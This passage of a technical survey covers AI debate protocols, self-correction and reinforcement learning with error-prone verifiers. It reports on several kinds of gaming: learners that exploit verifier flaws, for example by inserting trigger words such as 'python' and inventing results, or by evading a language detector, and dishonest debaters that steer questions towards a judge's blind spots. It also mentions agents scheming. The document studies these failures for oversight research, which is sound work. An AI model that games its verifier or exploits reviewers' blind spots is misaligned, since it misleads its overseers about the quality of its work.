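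If there are a million equally likely questions and ε = 1%, B may overwrite 10,000 answers. An argument that depends on 20 particular answers fails, because B can overwrite all 20. In a second example, 50,000 questions bear on the same fact, the correct answer to each is yes, and the verifier estimates the majority answer from a random sample. In the worst case, the judge wrongly answers no to 10,000 of them and B overwrites another 10,000. The other 30,000 answers, or 60%, are correct, so A wins. If only 30,000 questions bore on the fact, the same 20,000 wrong answers would leave a third correct, and A would lose.

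An argument must therefore draw on a large share of μ, not just on many questions. If the result is only a majority over a fixed collection of questions, the verifier can estimate it alone by sampling about as many questions as the protocol asks. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own experiment with handwritten digits. An AI prover or debater helps only when the computation processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions.

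The guarantee is weaker for debaters with limited computing power, because they can only consider rejection sets that they can describe efficiently. "Answers in an unusual format" is a short description, but specifying a random 1% of a million questions takes about 81,000 bits. B only needs to correct the errors that matter in the current debate, but it still has to recognise them. Irving's intuition is that something meaningful remains true for limited debaters, though he is not confident.

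### Using a saved copy of the debater

Even an efficient B cannot write down R in full. If each question is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, and R must include a decision on every one. Irving solves this by saving a copy of B, which he calls Cliff, and asking it for these decisions one at a time.

1. The debate begins with a question, and the verifier saves B's state at that moment.
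2. The verifier draws questions from μ and asks Cliff whether to reject each one, to check that Cliff does not reject too many.
3. A and B hold the debate. If Cliff rejects a question that comes up for the judge, B may set the answer.

The verifier restores Cliff to its saved state before every question. Cliff therefore can't remember its earlier rejections, or behave well during the check and then reject more questions during the debate. A and B act after the verifier has saved this state, so they can take into account what Cliff will reject.

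The check in step 2 needs no human judgement, because only Cliff answers. The verifier can easily tell a copy that rejects 1% of questions from one that rejects 2%, since in 10,000 draws the first will reject about 100, give or take 10, and the second about 200, give or take 14.

Cliff must plan far ahead. In an ordinary debate, B can wait until A relies on a doubtful answer and then object. Here, the saved state must already contain a strategy for deciding which questions that might come up are worth rejecting. Irving thinks this could be very hard.

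He suggests that B might build the strategy gradually as the debate moves from the main question to its subquestions, but he doesn't know how to make this work, because different branches may ask the same questions. Suppose the budget is 1% of μ and two branches both rely on a doubtful family of questions that makes up 0.8% of μ. Rejecting this family uses 0.8% of μ, however many branches ask about it. If each branch gets half the budget, neither can reject the family. But if each gets the full 1%, branches that reject different questions may together reject 2%.

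### Natural questions and disputed questions

All of this depends on μ, and Irving points out at least two candidates for it, which can be very different. One is the natural distribution, which might consist of the questions people normally receive. Another is the induced distribution, which consists of the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well.

Suppose a lawyer judges disputes about contract clauses and always misreads a clause with an exception inside another exception. In ordinary contracts, 1% of clauses are of this kind. A dishonest debater wins only if the dispute ends at one of them, so training favours strategies that lead there. If each round of training doubles the odds that the disputed clause is of this kind, the odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 128 to 99 after seven rounds and 1,024 to 99 after ten.

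Now 91% of the disputed questions fall in the 1% set, and the lawyer is wrong about all of them. A test on ordinary contracts would still show an error rate of 1%, so a low error rate on natural questions is not enough to make debate safe.

B's right to reject questions can help, but its effect depends on which distribution the budget is measured over. If it is the natural distribution, B can reject all nested exceptions, because they make up only 1% of ordinary clauses. False claims then lose, but so does every true claim that depends on a nested exception. If the budget is measured over disputed questions, the lawyer's errors exceed 1%, so the argument that B can correct all of them fails. Raising ε to 91% would restore that argument, but it would also let B overwrite almost every answer.

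Developers can always observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters, but they may not know the natural distribution. Under either distribution, the bound on the judge's errors remains an assumption.

The robustness condition of Chen and colleagues is closer to the induced distribution, because it counts only the questions that the computation asks. In a computation with 20 questions, one wrong answer is 5% of the total. If later questions depend on earlier answers, only the answers changed directly count towards the limit, not the changes that follow from them.

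Experiments can also avoid the problem of disputed questions by choosing the questions at random. Guan and colleagues did so in their test on handwritten digits, where no debater chose which parts of an image the judge saw. They also selected 50 images for which the final vote would stay the same even if an eighth of the judge's answers changed. The experiment shows that their protocol works under these conditions, but not that the vote would stay the same if a debater chose the parts.

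### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai raised two objections in the comments on Irving's post. One was that nobody can measure ε on the questions that matter most, because there are no known correct answers to check the judge's against.

Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on a team of experts with plenty of time. If they also know μ, which he concedes is hard, they can learn something about ε by comparing the judge with the team. If the judge agrees with a perfectly accurate team on all 300 questions in a sample drawn from μ, they can be 95% confident that the judge's error rate is below 1%.

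This is far easier than showing that a reviewer is reliable on every kind of requirement, which Zhang and colleagues' guarantee requires. An average error rate is enough because B can respond to the errors wherever they are. However, the comparison cannot detect mistakes that the judge and the experts share. If developers use the induced distribution, they must also repeat the comparison as training changes the debaters.

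Irving also suggested choosing ε for competitiveness rather than safety. Developers would raise ε until the protocol began to prevent useful work, then lower it slightly. He admits that this option "isn't amazing". A value chosen this way need not reflect how often the judge errs. If the judge is wrong on 3% of questions but useful work stops when ε exceeds 1%, developers will settle on a value too low for the guarantee to hold.

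Dai's other objection concerns which claims have arguments that can survive a fraction ε of errors. In Dai's analogy, a halting oracle, an imaginary black box that correctly answers whether any given program will eventually stop, replaces the human judge. The debate is about whether one particular program stops, and μ gives every program the same probability. Unless A can prove its answer without the black box, it will struggle to defend it. B can overwrite every black-box answer relevant to that program, because those answers concern only a tiny fraction of all programs.

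There are about 10³⁰ programs that are 100 bits long, so with ε = 1%, B may overwrite about 10²⁸ answers. Even an argument that consults the black box a billion times would fail. Dai assumed that B chooses what to reject after seeing the question under debate, and asked whether this was right. Irving's reply didn't address the analogy, but his protocol with the saved copy starts from the question.

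Many human judgements face the same problem. Suppose the debate depends on whether one study of caffeine has a serious flaw. All possible questions about that study, however worded, surely make up far less than 1% of the questions people normally receive. B can therefore overwrite every answer about the study, whether or not the judge was right. A distribution limited to questions about this study would prevent this, but developers would then need an error bound for the judge on that narrow subject.

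Because B can choose R after seeing the question, B can also stop false claims more easily. Even if the judge is wrong on 10% of all questions, the mistakes that matter in one debate may fit within a 1% budget, so a capable B can correct them. With a broad distribution, the protocol is more likely to reject too many claims than to accept a false one.

### How training selects the mistakes that reviewers miss

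Questions can drift towards a judge's blind spots even if no debater is looking for them. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving (2026), discuss plans to have AI agents do a growing share of the research on making more advanced AI safe. They assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage the work.

Much of this research consists of tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to the behaviour of another. Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

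Suppose 1,000 pieces of research contain 100 mistakes that reviewers would notice and ten that they would miss. If training removes 90 of the noticeable mistakes and none of the others, the total falls from 110 to 20, but reviewers now miss half of the mistakes instead of one in eleven. Reviewers' record on earlier work would therefore be a poor guide to the share of the remaining mistakes they catch.

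Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that designs a test for hidden misbehaviour and names the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers may not think to look for such mistakes. They may also have less time to review each piece of work, since agents can produce far more of it.

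A separate problem is combining sound research incorrectly. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming, that is, secretly pursuing its own goals. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming very unlikely. But they may all depend on the same unproven theory of how such agents behave.

For a rough calculation, suppose scheming initially has a probability of 50% and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers reduce the probability to about 0.1%. Now suppose that none of the papers contains a mistake, but after reading all ten there is still a 10% chance that the theory they share is wrong, which would make them worthless as evidence. The probability of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, which is roughly fifty times higher.

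Checking the papers in pairs may not reveal the problem, because a group can be dependent even if no two of its members are correlated. The dependence may come from the agents' shared training data and weights, reviewers' shared biases, or methods that the whole field uses.

Irving's protocol allows wrong answers to be correlated in any way, but it does not solve this problem because it assumes that the rule for combining the answers would give a safe result if the judge made no errors. Here that rule is at fault, and B has no wrong answer to correct if the judge evaluates every paper correctly. Bowkis and colleagues consider existing oversight methods, including debate, unsuitable for combining evidence with such complicated dependencies.

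They do suggest ways to study human error when correct answers are available. Researchers could give non-experts tasks that experts can assess reliably, or use research problems solved too recently for their solutions to be in a model's training data. Such tests could estimate ε for those tasks, though not necessarily for the questions that trained debaters would produce.

### Self-correction by random questions

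Errors that always occur on the same inputs are much easier to work around in some areas of mathematics. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1990), in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*, showed how to get reliable answers from a program that is always wrong on some unknown inputs.

Their method works for linear functions, which satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). One example is f(x) = 37x, keeping only the last three digits of every number, so there are 1,000 possible inputs and addition wraps around after 999. Suppose a program P computes f correctly except on ten inputs, one of which is 123. P then returns the same wrong answer every time it is run on 123.

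Instead, the questioner picks a random number r, asks P about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If r is 600, the two inputs are 723 and 600. The correct answers are 751 and 200, and their difference, 551, is the correct value of f(123), which P cannot compute directly.

Because r is uniformly random, so is x + r. P is therefore wrong about each of the two inputs with probability 1%, and wrong about at least one with probability at most 2%. P is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from r. If the questioner draws a new r for each attempt, the errors are independent, and a majority vote works as it would for the coin overseer.

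| Attempts | Majority wrong when asking about 123 directly | Majority wrong when asking about r and 123 + r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | at most 2% |
| 3 | 100% | at most 0.12% |
| 5 | 100% | at most 0.008% |

The 2% bound holds for every x, although the original 1% was only an average over inputs. It also holds if an adversary chooses which inputs P gets wrong, provided the adversary doesn't know r in advance. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) proves the same bound for linear functions with yes-or-no values, even when the questioner doesn't know which linear function the program is supposed to compute.

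This method removes the difference between natural and induced questions. Whichever x someone wants to know about, P receives only uniformly random inputs, and its error rate on those is 1%. Neither an adversary nor a learner can steer the questions towards the inputs P gets wrong, because the questioner supplies the randomness.

The same idea works for several other problems, including integer multiplication and the multiplication of matrices and polynomials over finite fields (Warmbrand, 2003, *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*). To multiply x by y, the questioner splits each number into two random parts and asks P for the four products of those parts. If P is wrong on at most one input in 16, all four answers are right with probability at least three quarters. Reducing the final error probability to one in a million then takes 166 attempts, or 664 calls to P.

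The questioner can estimate P's error rate without an answer key, which nobody knows how to do for most human judgements. The questioner draws two random inputs and checks that P's answers to them add up to its answer to their sum. A program that computed 38x instead of f(x) = 37x would always pass this test, so the questioner also needs at least one known fact about the right answers. Warmbrand therefore describes a second test, which checks that P's answer increases by 37 when the input increases by one.

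A property called random self-reducibility makes self-correction possible. If a function has this property, one can work out the answer to any question from the answers to other questions, each of which looks like a random draw regardless of the original question. Feigenbaum, Fortnow and Naik (1994), in *Two Remarks on Self-Correctability versus Random-Self-Reducibility*, note that every function with this property is self-correctable and that all known self-correctors use some form of it. They call it an open question whether self-correction always requires the property.

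Most human judgements are not known to have this property. For example, there is no known way to answer "Does this study have a serious flaw?" by asking two questions about random other studies. Rewording the question doesn't achieve this, because the new question is still about the same study. Debaters split a question into easier ones, but these also depend on the study, so the judge's blind spots may cover all of them.

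Chen and colleagues use a related structure to reduce the number of questions. They consider a judge whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes the claimed answers. The verifier picks a random point and queries the judge once to check that its answer to the encoded question there matches the claimed answer. Different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so this check will almost certainly reveal even one wrong answer by the prover. However, the random point usually doesn't correspond to a real question, so a human judge couldn't answer the query, even though a polynomial has a value there.

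*Prover-estimator debate* avoids needing such structure by requiring arguments that remain stable when some answers are wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems, with a stronger guarantee for the honest debater. It also proves that this protocol is instance-optimal, which roughly means that no other protocol does better on any particular problem without further assumptions about the structure of human judgements.

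## Reinforcement learning when the verifier errs at random

Developers who train language models to solve maths problems or write code usually have a program judge each answer, rather than relying on debate or self-correction, and accept that the program will sometimes be wrong. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They can deliberately add errors to the program's judgements and measure how those errors affect the model being trained.

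### Comparing answers within a group

The overseer here is a verifier, a program that compares a final answer with a key or runs code against a set of tests. It gives a reward of 1 for an answer it accepts and 0 for one it rejects.

In each training step, the learner writes several answers to the same problem, and the verifier gives each one a reward. The training program calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward. It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The most common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division.

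Suppose a learner writes eight answers, three of them correct, and the verifier makes no mistakes. The average reward is 0.375, so without dividing by the standard deviation, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the learner learns nothing from the rewards on that problem.

### How errors shrink the signal

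Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The false positive rate, FPR, is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and the false negative rate, FNR, is the probability that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer then earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. A single formula covers both cases:

E[reward | c] = FPR + J × c, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

J is Youden's index, a measure of how well a test separates two groups. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

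If a share c̄ of the group is correct, the expected average reward is FPR + J × c̄. Subtracting it gives

E[advantage | c] = J × (c − c̄).

The false positive rate cancels because it adds the same amount to every answer's expected reward. This leaves the advantage a perfect verifier would give, multiplied by J.

With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3, J is 0.5. Correct answers receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. In the group with three correct answers out of eight, the expected average reward is 0.3875, so a correct answer has an expected advantage of 0.3125 and a wrong one −0.1875. Both advantages are exactly half their values without verifier errors.

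This derivation assumes that an answer's chance of misjudgement depends only on whether the answer is correct. In the notation of the earlier sections, θ(x) equals FPR at every wrong answer and FNR at every correct one. The two rates may differ between problems, as *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) allows, but two wrong answers to the same problem must be equally likely to pass. Errors within a group don't have to be independent, because expected values add whether or not the errors are independent.

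El Mansouri and colleagues show that dividing by the standard deviation changes the factor to J × σ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ̃ is that of the noisy ones. In the example with J = 0.5, the factor is still about 0.50 when half the learner's answers are correct, but drops to 0.31 when 90% are.

### Rate or fate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether errors only slow learning down or can also change where it ends. In the simplest version of their model, the learner gives a wrong answer to a particular problem with probability p, which changes over time according to

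dp/dt = −η × (J/σ̃) × p²(1 − p)².

Here η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the learner ends up answering correctly.
- If J is zero, the rewards push p in neither direction, and it only drifts at random.
- If J is below zero, p rises towards 1 and the learner unlearns what it knew.

As long as J is positive, noise affects the speed of learning but not its final outcome. The learner must sometimes answer correctly at the start, since otherwise there are no correct answers to reinforce.

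As a rule of thumb, Rad and colleagues estimate that a learner needs about twice as many steps when J is 0.5. Their equation implies a longer delay near the end of training. With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3, reducing p from 50% to 10% takes about 2.4 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and reducing it to 1% takes about five times as long. With a perfect verifier, the rewards hardly vary once the learner is nearly always right, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the effect of the few remaining mistakes. A noisy verifier keeps rejecting some correct answers, so the standard deviation stays large and the learner loses this magnification.

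Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python programming tasks with different amounts of artificial noise. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But training lasted only two passes through the data, and some noisy runs did not reach the accuracy of training without noise. At J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors (Gupta and Joshi, 2026).

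The standard deviation of the rewards may explain why false positives did more damage at the same J. If a learner is right 15% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.35 with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.6, and 0.48 with the two rates swapped. The equation divides by the standard deviation, so learning is about a third faster with the higher FNR.

### Flipping every reward for a question

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems. For a randomly chosen share f of the questions, they reversed the rewards of all four answers, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. FPR and FNR therefore both equal f, and J is 1 − 2f.

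With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, J is only 0.2. The learner's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for a learner trained without noise. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed, as the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts. Lv and colleagues used an older algorithm, which subtracts a learned prediction of the reward instead of the group average. The same scaling by J applies, because subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer doesn't change the average update.

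It makes little difference here whether the flips were drawn afresh each time or fixed for each question. Lv and colleagues show results for 150 steps of 128 questions each, or 19,200 questions. If the learner was working through 57,000 questions without repetition, it had not finished its first pass, so it could not have exploited a permanent error on a particular question.

The result is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because this model needed little information about correctness to improve. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "we know that" and "first I need to". The score still peaked at 70.21%, before the model's reasoning became so long that it ran out of space to answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a result in which purely random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared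 with 29.1 for correct rewards. One possible explanation is that the model had seen the test during its original training. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half of MATH-500.

Other models tolerated less noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the verdicts on 30% of questions were reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning at the resulting J of 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning, since it also did poorly without noise. Random fluctuation may also have contributed. Rad and colleagues' equation describes average behaviour, but real training uses only a few answers per question. A signal reduced to 0.4 of its strength needs roughly 1/0.4², or about six, times as many verdicts to be equally distinguishable from chance. If a model rarely answers correctly, its signal is weak even before noise is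 added.

### Errors that a whole group shares

Lv and colleagues reversed whole questions because they thought flipping answers one by one would slow learning but hardly affect the final result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared the two kinds of noise in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and found the opposite pattern in most of their runs.

Two models trained on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and were then evaluated on 90 others with no noise added to the verifier. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. In every noisy condition, each test result had a 10% chance of being flipped, but the conditions differed in which results flipped together. The table gives the best validation score, with the number of training runs in brackets.

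| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no noise) | 0.900 (4) | 0.905 (3) |
| All results for a group of programs | 0.891 (6) | 0.900 (3) |
| One test's results across a group | 0.893 (2) | 0.891 (1) |
| All results for one program | 0.864 (2) | 0.866 (1) |
| Nothing; each result flips separately | 0.854 (2) | 0.875 (1) |

Noise shared by a whole group reduced performance by at most 1.4 points, while noise applied separately to programs or results reduced it by 3.0 to 4.6. Plesner and colleagues warn that most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the size and reliability of the gap remain uncertain. The experiments with more runs tested whole-group flips on Qwen3 8B. In these, the average loss over two late evaluations stayed within one point for noise rates up to 20%, but at 20% the data were also compatible with a loss of 2.9 points. The learner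 also had one reliable signal throughout, because the noise never altered the penalty for failing to present a program in the required format.

Shared flips might do less harm because reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage without changing its size. At a noise rate of 10%, nine groups in ten push the learner in the right direction and one pushes it equally hard in the wrong direction, so on average 80% of the signal remains. This is true even after dividing by the standard deviation.

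Separate flips can create reward differences between equally correct answers. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct and the verifier accepts or rejects each as a whole. If an error flips the whole group, the verifier rejects all eight, but every advantage stays at zero and no harm follows. If each verdict flips separately with probability 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one does. When exactly one does, the rejected answer gets an advantage of −2.65 after the division, so the training program pushes hard against a correct answer. In an evenly split group, no advantage is larger than 1 in size. Such errors cancel out over many groups, but until then they add random movement. Groups with identical rewards are common, and made up about two thirds of all groups in Xin's experiment with a small model.

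Plesner and colleagues also worked out what happens when a group shares its errors but false positives and false negatives occur separately. Take an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3 again. Let one coin decide whether the verifier accepts all the wrong answers in the group, and another whether it rejects all the correct ones. In a group with both kinds of answer:

- neither error occurs with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the advantages are right;
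- both errors occur with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the advantages are reversed;
- exactly one error occurs with probability 0.38, all rewards are equal, and the advantages are zero.

The average signal is 0.56 − 0.06 = 0.5 times the original, and this factor equals J. The formula is still exact even though the errors are perfectly correlated within each kind.

Correlated errors within a group do limited damage because other groups get new coin flips. If one flip decided for a whole training run, each verdict would still have a 10% chance of being wrong, but one run in ten would train on verdicts that were all reversed. Plesner and colleagues drew new noise every time the learner returned to a problem, and they state that their experiments do not model persistent blind spots. If they had kept the first draw for each problem, the verifier would have rewarded failure on about 37 of the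 374 problems at every visit.

### Losses under a fixed training budget

El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses from random errors. They trained small models for ten passes through GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and flipped each answer's reward independently at random. With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3, accuracy fell from 74.33% to 65.92% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 65.69% to 52.99% for Llama-3.2-1B. With rates of 0.4 and 0.5, which leave a J of 0.1, the two models reached 48.38% and 34.98%.

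Rad and colleagues' basic equation leaves out a penalty that developers often apply when a learner moves too far from its original behaviour. The strength of this penalty, β, stays the same when noise weakens the reward. The learner settles where the reward and the penalty balance. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this point is strictly worse with noise than without it, so longer training cannot fully recover the performance lost to noise.

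However, the predicted difference is tiny at the penalty they used, β = 0.01. These runs didn't divide by the standard deviation, and in that case the same reasoning implies that a learner free to adjust its answers to each problem multiplies its original odds of being correct by e^(J/β). With J = 0.5, that factor is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, so the learner should become almost perfect on its training problems even with noise. The penalty alone therefore can't explain a loss of eight or more points.

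The limited budget and the details of the set-up are more likely causes. The main runs did not use clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much a single update can change the probability of an answer. In a shorter test at the same error rates, adding a standard form of clipping raised the noisy Llama model from 47.04% to 53.79%.

El Mansouri and colleagues propose a correction that developers can use if they know the error rates. It subtracts FPR from each reward and divides the result by J, which makes the average reward equal to the true one. Since the group average cancels FPR anyway, the correction doubles every advantage when J is 0.5. It can't identify which verdicts were wrong, yet it recovered more than half of the Qwen model's loss. This suggests that part of the damage came from a weaker signal rather than from missing information, as the theory of Rad and colleagues would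 predict. But the corrected Llama model reached 68.51%, almost three points above the run without noise. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also help the model generalise. These figures come from one fixed random seed, so chance is another possible explanation.

### Eight verdicts that count as 1.7

In these experiments, researchers decided which errors would occur together, whereas Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 among errors that rule-based verifiers make without added noise. This is an intraclass correlation, which compares how much error rates vary between groups with how much individual errors vary within them.

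The figure of 1.7 effective verdicts comes from dividing the eight verdicts by the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of their average:

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 8 / 4.71 ≈ 1.7.

In a preliminary comparison with a larger model, the correlation was 0.66, which reduces the effective number to 1.4.

For estimating the verifier's average error rate, a group of eight verdicts is worth about 1.7 independent ones, so the 512 verdicts in 64 groups are worth about 109. But group-relative training uses the differences between answers' scores, and an error that affects every answer in a group equally cancels out. If a verifier rejects eight correct answers because all of them contain a square root, the learner gains nothing from the group but isn't misled by it. Clustering therefore means that extra answers to the same problem do little to average out the verifier's errors, but it doesn't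 limit the learner to 1.7 useful comparisons per group.

Xin also scored the same answers with four sets of rules to check how often the choice of verifier would change the direction of an update. Even between the two most different sets, at least one advantage changed sign in only 0.83% of groups.

Differences in difficulty between problems could in principle explain all of the 0.53. A verifier would produce the same figure if it erred independently with probability 54% on each answer to 5% of the problems and never erred on the rest. Xin leaves separating difficulty from other causes to future work.

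### The hope that errors average out

These results support an optimistic view of human oversight, which also draws on work on image recognition. A neural network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label remains slightly more common than any single wrong one. If the twenty noisy labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, each digit gets two of them on average, and the correct digit gets three labels in total. Over thousands of images, that small lead is enough for the network to learn the correct labels. If people's mistakes in rating AI systems were of this kind, they might only reduce performance a little and require some extra training.

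Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the comparison. He argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A learner that predicts ratings very well will therefore also predict the raters' errors, and one that maximises ratings will seek out cases where they are wrong.

If people labeling images of digits mark 1% of the 7s as 1s at random, nothing in the images indicates which ones, so the network's best guess for every 7 is still 7. If the mislabeled 1% are instead all the 7s with a crossbar, the network can learn that rule as easily as any other, and more data will only make it more confident.

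Yudkowsky's argument concerns a learner that predicts and maximises ratings perfectly, so it doesn't establish how soon a less capable learner would start exploiting errors in the ratings. The experiments with random flips don't show this either. A learner can exploit a verifier's errors only if they depend on something in its output that it can control, and with random flips, it can't tell from an answer whether the verifier will misjudge it.

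## Reinforcement learning when the verifier errs on particular outputs

The mistakes of real checkers, unlike random flips, usually depend on what the answer looks like. Xin had people label 340 answers that included a unit, from a sample chosen to include many disputed cases. A checker that required an exact match with the key judged only 60% of them correctly, while one that compared the numbers judged all of them correctly. A learner can avoid the first checker's errors by leaving out the unit. But if a checker wrongly accepts certain kinds of answers, a learner can also learn to write more of them.

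### Sums with a faulty checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such mistakes into a verifier in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. A program can check these sums perfectly, so the experimenters always knew the correct verdict as well as the faulty one.

Two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, were trained for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. At each step, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems, 256 in total. Because the problems were always new, a model could benefit from the verifier's mistakes only if they depended on a property its answers had in common, rather than on one particular problem.

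The experimenters tried four kinds of error:

- Random errors: the verifier accepts 20% or 50% of wrong answers, or rejects 20% or 50% of correct ones.
- Rejected formats: it rejects correct answers that contain the LaTeX code for a displayed formula or, in another version, correct answers that lack it.
- Near misses: it accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one (71.7 to 87.6 in the example) or, in a looser version, within 100%.
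- Trigger words: it accepts every answer that contains a particular word, "Certainly" in some runs and "python" in others.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training, on 500 new problems with 16 attempts at each.

| Verifier's errors | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random, accepts 20% of wrong answers | 84.0 | 89.7 |
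| Random, accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random, rejects 20% of correct answers | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Random, rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers with the formula code | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects answers without the formula code | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts answers with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
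| Accepts answers with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of random errors and rejected formats as a delay, in which the learner falls behind but ends at a similar level. This description fits Qwen, which lost at most 3.4 points, better than OLMo, which was still 13.5 points behind after training with a verifier that rejected half of its correct answers. OLMo might have caught up with more training steps, but the experiment doesn't show this.

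Rejecting correct answers in a particular format does little lasting harm as long as the learner can find a way to avoid the rejection. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that made the English detector fail. If a verifier rejects every correct answer in some subject, however, the learner gets no useful signal in that subject.

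When the verifier accepted near misses, the learner improved but plateaued at a lower level. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer the learner wrote. Nearly all answers then earned the same reward, so their advantages were zero and learning stalled. Youden's index J had fallen to about zero. In the theory for random errors, J is a property of the verifier, but here the learner changed J by changing its answers.

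Performance collapsed when the trigger was "python". The results were qualitatively the same across three random seeds and with a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

### Why one word stalls learning and another destroys it

Both learners changed their usual answers beyond adding the trigger word. The learner whose trigger was "Certainly" opened with that word and then solved the problem step by step, mostly correctly. The learner whose trigger was "python" wrote what looked like a program, followed by a made-up result. In one case it gave −33.054 for the sum that equals 79.637.

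J can't explain this difference. Neither verifier rejected any correct answers, so J never fell below zero, and the theory for random errors would not predict that a learner loses skills it already had. But that theory assumes that all wrong answers to a problem are equally likely to pass. Here, wrong answers passed if they contained the trigger word and failed otherwise. At the start of training, a step-by-step answer earned a reward only about one time in five, while an answer with the trigger word always did, so made-up results replaced real calculations.

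To measure how a trigger relates to the task, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage:

C(t) = the mean of A*(y) over all answers y that contain the trigger t.

A*(y) is the advantage answer y would get from a perfect verifier. Suppose one of four answers to a problem is correct. After division by the standard deviation, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. C is 0.58 if the trigger appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer, and −0.58 if it appears only in two wrong answers. A positive C means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than average.

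The experimenters then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers before training. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
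| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Rewarding the two phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. These phrases occur in ordinary correct working, so the learner kept calculating but had less incentive to improve. Rewarding "reason step by" caused a collapse, because the learner kept repeating the instructions and never gave an answer. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage as "reason step by" but was less than half as common at the start. It disappeared during training and did no harm.

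A small calculation by Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, shows why the starting frequency can matter so much. Suppose a learner can give only three responses: a correct one with probability G, a wrong one that the verifier accepts with probability H, and one that it rejects. If the learner has a separate adjustable score for each response and follows the average reward exactly, the logarithm of H/G changes at the rate

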